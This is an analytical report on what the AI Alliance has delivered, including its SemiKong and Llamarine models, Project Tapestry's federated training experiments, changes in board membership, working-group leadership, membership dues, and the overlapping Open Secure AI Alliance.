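The claim that SemiKong outperforms commercial products was weak even in 2024 and is now out of date. The paper describes both versions of the model as available, but its abstract describes the data release as planned, while its conclusion describes the data as already published. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) cites SemiKong, but a citation does not show that anyone used the model.

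Aitomatic later made Llamarine, a model for maritime navigation, by further training a Llama model on nautical textbooks and research. In October 2025 the AI Alliance published a post whose title presents the move from semiconductors to shipping as a "blueprint" for safety-critical industries. Such industries would need a better test than SemiKong's, because an instruction can be clear and concise but still wrong, and a wrong instruction can run a ship aground.

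IBM Research made the materials models, which are trained on descriptions of molecules and help chemists predict molecular properties. IBM trained one of them, SMI-TED, on 91 million molecules from the public database PubChem and released the weights. The Alliance has a working group on materials that builds on these models.

### How Project Tapestry is meant to work

All the language models above start from weights that a single company chose to release. On 8 April, the AI Alliance (2026) launched Project Tapestry, an attempt to train a shared model that no single company controls. This goes well beyond the original pledge.

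About 30 researchers and partners met in Paris in May to plan Project Tapestry. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic argued that participants should not have things "yanked" from them "because somebody changed their business model". He named no company, but he had built SemiKong on Llama. He wanted the system's design to protect participants so they would not have to rely on contracts or goodwill.

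The training would go in a cycle:

1. Every participating site receives a copy of the same base model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data and its own computers.
3. The site sends back the changes in the model's weights, but not the data.
4. The project's core team reviews the changes and merges those it accepts. The simplest way is to average them.
5. Every site receives the merged model, and the cycle starts again.

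A site can also train and keep a private version for its own language, laws or industry. Dean Wampler of IBM told the workshop that averaging alone would not be enough, and that the core team would also need a history of every contribution and a way to undo a bad one, much as open-source programmers have for code. In his slides, *What Is Consortium Training*, he envisages tens of sites around one central node.

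Keeping training data local does not guarantee that it stays secret, because an attacker can sometimes infer facts about it from the changes in a model's weights. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical website in June 2026, a provisional group on security and privacy was assigned to analyse such leaks.

### Milestone Zero

Project Tapestry's first experiments finished on 1 September 2026. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page lists four sites that trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights: BharatGen (an Indian programme for national AI models), Monash University in Australia, and sites in Sydney and Virginia whose institutions it doesn't name. Flower Labs, Aitomatic and Stony Brook University were also partners. There were two proofs of concept, each probably joining just two sites, since the next stage is meant to "move from two nodes to many".

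The clearest finding is that halving the number of times sites merged their work made the result about a third worse, with the total amount of training held constant. This makes sense because the copies drift apart as each one adapts to its own data, and the longer they drift, the less useful their average becomes. But frequent merging requires good connections between sites. The Alliance's summary omits the measure behind "a third worse" and the size of the models, so it is hard to know how well the figure would hold for a large model.

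Unequal hardware caused a second difficulty. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one. It finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner, so it gained little from the Australian site's work. A consortium that wants to combine national laboratories with small universities will have to solve this, or its best-equipped members will have little reason to stay. The system coped well with interruptions, because when one site dropped out, the other continued with the latest update it had.

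The most disappointing result came from the cultural experiment. Partners want models that reflect their own societies, so the team continued a model's training on culturally grounded text. This changed the model's answers to surveys about values, but not significantly its behaviour in open-ended use. A contributor's test runs for this work used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and the survey effect did not hold up in the version tuned to follow instructions, the kind most people use. The Alliance deserves credit for publishing a result that weakens one of the project's main selling points.

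Milestone Zero shows that institutions in different countries can train a model together without moving their data. The headline findings do not compare the shared model with one that a partner could have trained alone, which is the comparison that matters most to a potential partner, or with one trained on all the data in one place.

The AI Alliance promised a first base model by the end of 2026, and described it as a "small model from scratch" with the first national or institutional versions built on it. By the end of November it had announced neither that model nor any results from Milestone One, which was due to run from September to November. A small model could still arrive on time. The roadmap puts a frontier-scale attempt at the larger goal, a system "more performant than any other", in summer 2027 or later, and only if the project has enough computing power, data and money. Antoine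 Bosselut of EPFL, who presented the Swiss open model Apertus in Paris, had advised the coalition to manage expectations carefully.

### Meta's and IBM's own models

Most developers associate the Alliance's founders with two families of open models, Meta's Llama and IBM's Granite. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, five months before the Alliance existed. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, both with downloadable weights under Meta's own licence, which restricts some uses. Meta then kept its new Muse models closed, but announced in August 2026 that it would open one of them, Muse Spark 1.2.

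IBM has released open models more steadily. It first offered Granite in 2023 through its commercial platform, and since May 2024 it has released Granite models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Most are small models for business tasks, and they do not compete with the strongest systems.

IBM's change came after the Alliance launched, so the Alliance might have encouraged it. But IBM also had a commercial reason, since it sells the software and services that companies use to run open models. Meta's record is stronger evidence against crediting the Alliance. Both companies co-founded it and accepted the same objectives, yet Meta stopped opening its newest models while IBM continued. The Alliance caused neither Meta's move away from openness nor its return in August 2026.

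The table shows how far each output got on the delivery scale and how much of it the Alliance can claim.

| Output | Delivery scale | What the Alliance can claim |
|---|---|---|
| GEOBench-VLM and GEO-Bench-2 | Output released | Some credit for bringing members together and for hosting or promoting the work; members' researchers built both |
| CUBE | Output released | A home for the code and help in finding partners; ServiceNow leads the work |
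| SemiKong | Output released; status of the data unclear | A substantial share, because Nguyen and colleagues thank the Alliance for the "impetus, resources, and platform" |
| Llamarine and IBM's materials models | Output released | Mainly promotion and a working group |
| Project Tapestry | Work started; first experiments complete, no base model yet | The project as a whole, including any failure to deliver |
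| Llama, Muse and Granite | Released by their owners on their own terms | None of the models |

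## Participation records: which members stayed active

Much of the Alliance's research came from a few members, especially IBM, ServiceNow and Aitomatic. The other members' activity is harder to track because the Alliance announces who joins but rarely reports what they do afterward.

### Membership counts

The Alliance began with 57 organisations. A year later it had more than 140, according to *The State of Open Source Trust* by Spisak, Greco and colleagues, and in June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) reported more than 180. IBM's *AI Alliance Announces Expansion to Indonesia* (2026) gives a total of 195 by February 2026. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, a notice for a webinar that July, gives 205 organisations in 29 countries. Growth has slowed from a net gain of more than 80 in the first year to about 25 in the 13 months after June 2025. These net totals don't show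 how many founding members have left.

The count is also a poor measure of activity, because joining the Community is free and the Alliance does not specify how much a member should contribute. According to the AI Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?*, applicants should still have their executives' support and commit resources, which can be money, skilled people, software or computing power. Organisations can apply only by invitation, according to the AI Alliance's *Join our community*. But the Alliance does not seem to publish what any member has given, so an organisation that lends five engineers adds as much to the count as one that lends only its name.

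Project totals are also a poor guide to activity. The webinar notice mentions more than 30 open projects, down from 93 core and affiliated projects in December 2024. The drop probably reflects stricter counting rather than the end of two thirds of the work.

### The two boards

The founders promised a single governing board, but in June 2025 the Alliance announced one for each of its two non-profit bodies. A steering committee with representatives from 20 member organisations would continue to oversee projects. This committee is the closest match to the promised technical oversight committee, but the Alliance did not name the committee's members in the announcement.

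IBM and Meta were each to supply a co-chair for both boards. The Alliance named Anthony Annunziata as IBM's co-chair but identified Meta's only as "a representative".

| Date | Community board | Association board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | IBM, Meta (unnamed), BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, ETH Zurich (unnamed) | IBM, Meta (unnamed), Aitomatic, ServiceNow |
| April 2026 | IBM, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons; Meta and ETH Zurich "To be announced" | IBM, Aitomatic, ServiceNow; Meta "To be announced" |
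| June 2026 | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery |
| August 2026 | IBM (chairman), Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Yann LeCun | IBM |
| 29 November 2026 | Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Yann LeCun | No names |

The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still showed Meta's seats as empty in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The Alliance was by then calling Annunziata its chairman rather than its co-chair. By June it no longer listed seats for Meta or ETH Zurich, and Sean Hughes of ServiceNow was no longer on the Association's board. The August version of the page added LeCun, who had left Meta and co-founded a start-up, AMI Labs. He does not represent Meta, and may appear with the board because he is the Alliance's chief science adviser.

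The evidence does not show that Meta left the Alliance, even though it was keeping its newest models closed at the time. In February 2026 an IBM press release quoted Berni Moestafa, Meta's head of public policy in Indonesia, on "our partnership with IBM in the AI Alliance". In July the AI Alliance still displayed Meta among its members on the Association's page. The display was labelled "200+ member organizations", so it probably covered the whole Alliance and does not show that Meta paid the Association's dues. Meta thus remained a member in name until at least July, but none of the five records lists anyone from Meta on either board.

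More recently, Annunziata's name was missing from both boards on the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page of 29 November, and neither IBM nor the Alliance appears to have given a reason. He may have changed jobs, or the Alliance may have been halfway through updating the page. An unfinished update would also explain the empty Association board, since a trade association with no directors would be very odd.

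IBM was still involved. The AI Alliance's *Blogs* page lists a 7 October meetup with IBM and the database company Neo4j, held at an IBM office. On 5 November the Alliance publicised a reference architecture for AI systems in India that IBM had published with BharatGen and the company NxtGen. Agata Ferretti, who works at IBM Research in Zurich, was still the Alliance's lead for Europe at the end of November.

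Directors from smaller organisations have given the boards their continuity. Four appear in all five records: Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, Jose Plehn of BrightQuery and Christopher Nguyen of Aitomatic. Common Crawl, which collects web data, and BrightQuery, a business data company, were not founding members. In June 2025 both boards expected to grow as membership grew. The Community's board has stayed roughly its original size, while the Association's has shrunk. The Association's history is harder to follow because it has used at least five names, including the AI Alliance Industry Association and the Open Source AI Association.

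### The Community's tax status

In June 2025 the Alliance called the Community "a registered 501(c)(3) organization", referring to the section of US tax law that covers charities. But according to a notice at the foot of its website in late November 2026, the Community's application for that status was still "pending with the IRS", the federal tax authority.

Both statements could be true if "registered" meant only that the body had incorporated under state law, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the tax status was settled. A charity can operate while it waits for a decision, so the delay need not have held up any project. The delay matters more to donors, whom the Alliance invites to give through its website, because they cannot yet be sure their gifts are tax-deductible.

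### Working-group leads and code

Working groups are a better indicator of members' activity than the boards, and IBM employees lead most of the groups that have a published list of leaders. The table shows the employers of the co-leads of three groups, taken from the AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* and *Open Foundation Models and Data* as of December 2025, and its *Skills & Education Working Group* as of March 2026.

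| Working group | IBM | Meta | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | 1 | 1 | None |
| Foundation models and data | 1 | None | ServiceNow 1, Aitomatic 1 |
| Skills and education | 3 | 1 | None |

Five of the nine co-leads came from IBM and two from Meta. None came from a university, a public agency or a non-profit, although such organizations made up more than half of the founding members. The lists may be out of date, because in March 2026 the skills group's page still described the competencies guide as "under development", long after the Alliance had published it.

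Code repositories show when someone changed a file but seldom who employs that person. One AI Alliance project page had "TODO" where the contributors' names should be. The AI Alliance had 50 public repositories on GitHub in spring 2026, and contributors had updated at least ten of them in the nine days to 5 March. Four of those ten were for housekeeping: a glossary, an events database, the website and a website template.

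A few projects do credit organisations. Good First Issue's *The-AI-Alliance repositories* attributes the code for GEO-Bench-2 to the Technical University of Munich, IBM and ServiceNow. That code last changed on 30 April 2026. Contributors were still updating the evaluation reference stack on 29 June and the Open Trusted Data Initiative, which catalogues datasets with clear licences and origins, on 1 July. An incubator for projects entering the Alliance had not changed since January 2025.

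The safety survey from the end of 2024 shows more fully who did the work, because Spisak and colleagues listed their employers. Seven of the 11 contributors worked for IBM or Meta: four at IBM Research, one at IBM's subsidiary Red Hat and two at Meta. Two more worked for HydroX AI, and the other two were at the universities of Toronto and Trento.

### Twelve founding members

The next table shows the latest evidence that each of 12 founding members of different kinds had a role in the Alliance. Having a role means holding a board seat, leading a working group, or contributing to a project or its code.

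| Founding member | Latest evidence of a role | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Published the reference architecture for India with two partners | November 2026 |
| Aitomatic | Seat on the Community's board; its chief executive is Project Tapestry's chief architect | November 2026 |
| MLCommons | Seat on the Community's board | November 2026 |
| ServiceNow | Leads CUBE; GEO-Bench-2 code; seat on the Association's board | April 2026 |
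| Meta | Co-lead of the skills group | March 2026 |
| National Science Foundation | Its national research resource gave researchers access to three members' products | September 2025 |
| AMD and Intel | Acknowledged in the hardware guide | September 2024 |
| Partnership on AI | Its deployment guidance was the Alliance's safeguard at launch | December 2023 |
| Hugging Face, NASA and Stability AI | None beyond membership | No date |

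The members in the lower rows were not necessarily inactive. The Alliance has not named the organisations on its steering committee in its announcements, so any of the 12 might have a seat, and a company's engineers can contribute code without holding a title. The National Science Foundation ran the programme to which Alliance members contributed and may not have acted as a member at all. In July 2026, the Alliance still displayed AMD, Intel and Hugging Face as members, alongside Meta.

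Prominence at launch was a poor guide to later activity. AIwire's *The IBM-Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023) listed a dozen "heavyweights", including seven members of this sample: IBM, Meta, AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Of those seven, only IBM has a visible role from the second half of 2026. The other two sampled members with recent roles, Aitomatic and MLCommons, were not on AIwire's list. Aitomatic is the only one of the 12 sampled members that the AI Alliance names in the Tapestry consortium.

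### Dues and the 2026 campaign

The Association, unlike the Community, charges its members. As of January 2026, annual dues were $1,250 for companies with fewer than 100 people, $15,000 for those with 100 to 999, and $50,000 for larger ones. "Anchor" members, who joined by invitation, paid $75,000 for a seat on the program steering committee and the option to lead or co-lead a working group.

This makes the participation record harder to interpret, because a company could buy two of the usual signs of an active member. It also fits poorly with the Alliance's description of the Community on GitHub as a body for "not just those who can pay to have a seat at the table". The Community is legally separate, but the steering committee announced in June 2025 was for the Alliance as a whole.

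By July 2026 the Alliance had replaced these tiers with Platinum, Gold, Silver and a tier for start-ups and small firms, and it no longer published prices. Platinum members get a seat on a policy steering committee, and Gold members can vote in its elections. The dues pay for policy work planned for 2026 and 2027: a publicity campaign, explainers on key topics, briefings for Congress and federal agencies, and a proposed policy framework for AI. The explainers could help meet the founders' pledge on public education, although the Association plans them as part of a campaign against rules that might block open models. In a summary of its July webinar, the AI Alliance said the Association would also raise money for projects such as Tapestry.

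The two bodies share 2026 targets of more than $100 million in funding and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing, where one GPU-year is a single AI processor running for a year. They also aim for 500 contributing organisations, 10,000 contributors and a network of 250,000. At least two of these targets looked far off. The Alliance had 205 members in July and put its community at 50,000 in August, which left a few months to more than double its membership and increase its community fivefold. It is unclear how much of the money or computing has arrived.

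### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In late July 2026, Nvidia and other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate coalition that develops open models, agent software and security tools for defending against cyberattacks. w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists IBM, Hugging Face and ServiceNow among its founding members. The Linux Foundation also joined and gave its reasons in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

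By October, the partner list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* included nine founding members of the AI Alliance: Anyscale, Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, LangChain, the Linux Foundation, Red Hat and ServiceNow. It omitted Meta and AMD but included Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, none of which joined the AI Alliance in 2023.

IBM seems to have joined the new coalition in addition to its work in the AI Alliance, not as a replacement, since it was still publishing and holding events with the Alliance in October and November. IBM and Red Hat brought the coalition Lightwell, a service that supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software, which is a narrower job than the AI Alliance's. ServiceNow's position is less clear, but Hughes's name had gone from the Association's board before the new coalition launched, so the launch cannot explain his departure.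 NVIDIA did not mention the AI Alliance in its announcement.

The two coalitions overlap on safety tools. At the Open Secure AI Alliance's launch, Nvidia released NOOA, an open framework meant to make the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and audit, similar to the work of the AI Alliance's safety group. The newer coalition settled its governance faster. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, reported its move to the foundation on 2 September, little more than five weeks after the launch. The AI Alliance took 18 months to incorporate, and an IBM employee then chaired it.

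### Outside assessments

Independent comment on the Alliance is easiest to find from its launch, when there was little to judge except its list of members. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* asked whether the coalition was a "new or false hope". ITCandor's *AI Alliance Foundation 2023* (2023) considered Nvidia and OpenAI the most notable absentees. AIwire observed that technical alliances often come and go with the economy but thought this one seemed "a bit different", and the Alliance has survived so far.

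None of these writers could test what members did afterwards, and the totals the Alliance has since published do not show it either. An independent reviewer could learn more by matching code contributors to their employers. The two bodies' annual tax filings, which US non-profits generally have to make public, would also help because they name the directors and report income.
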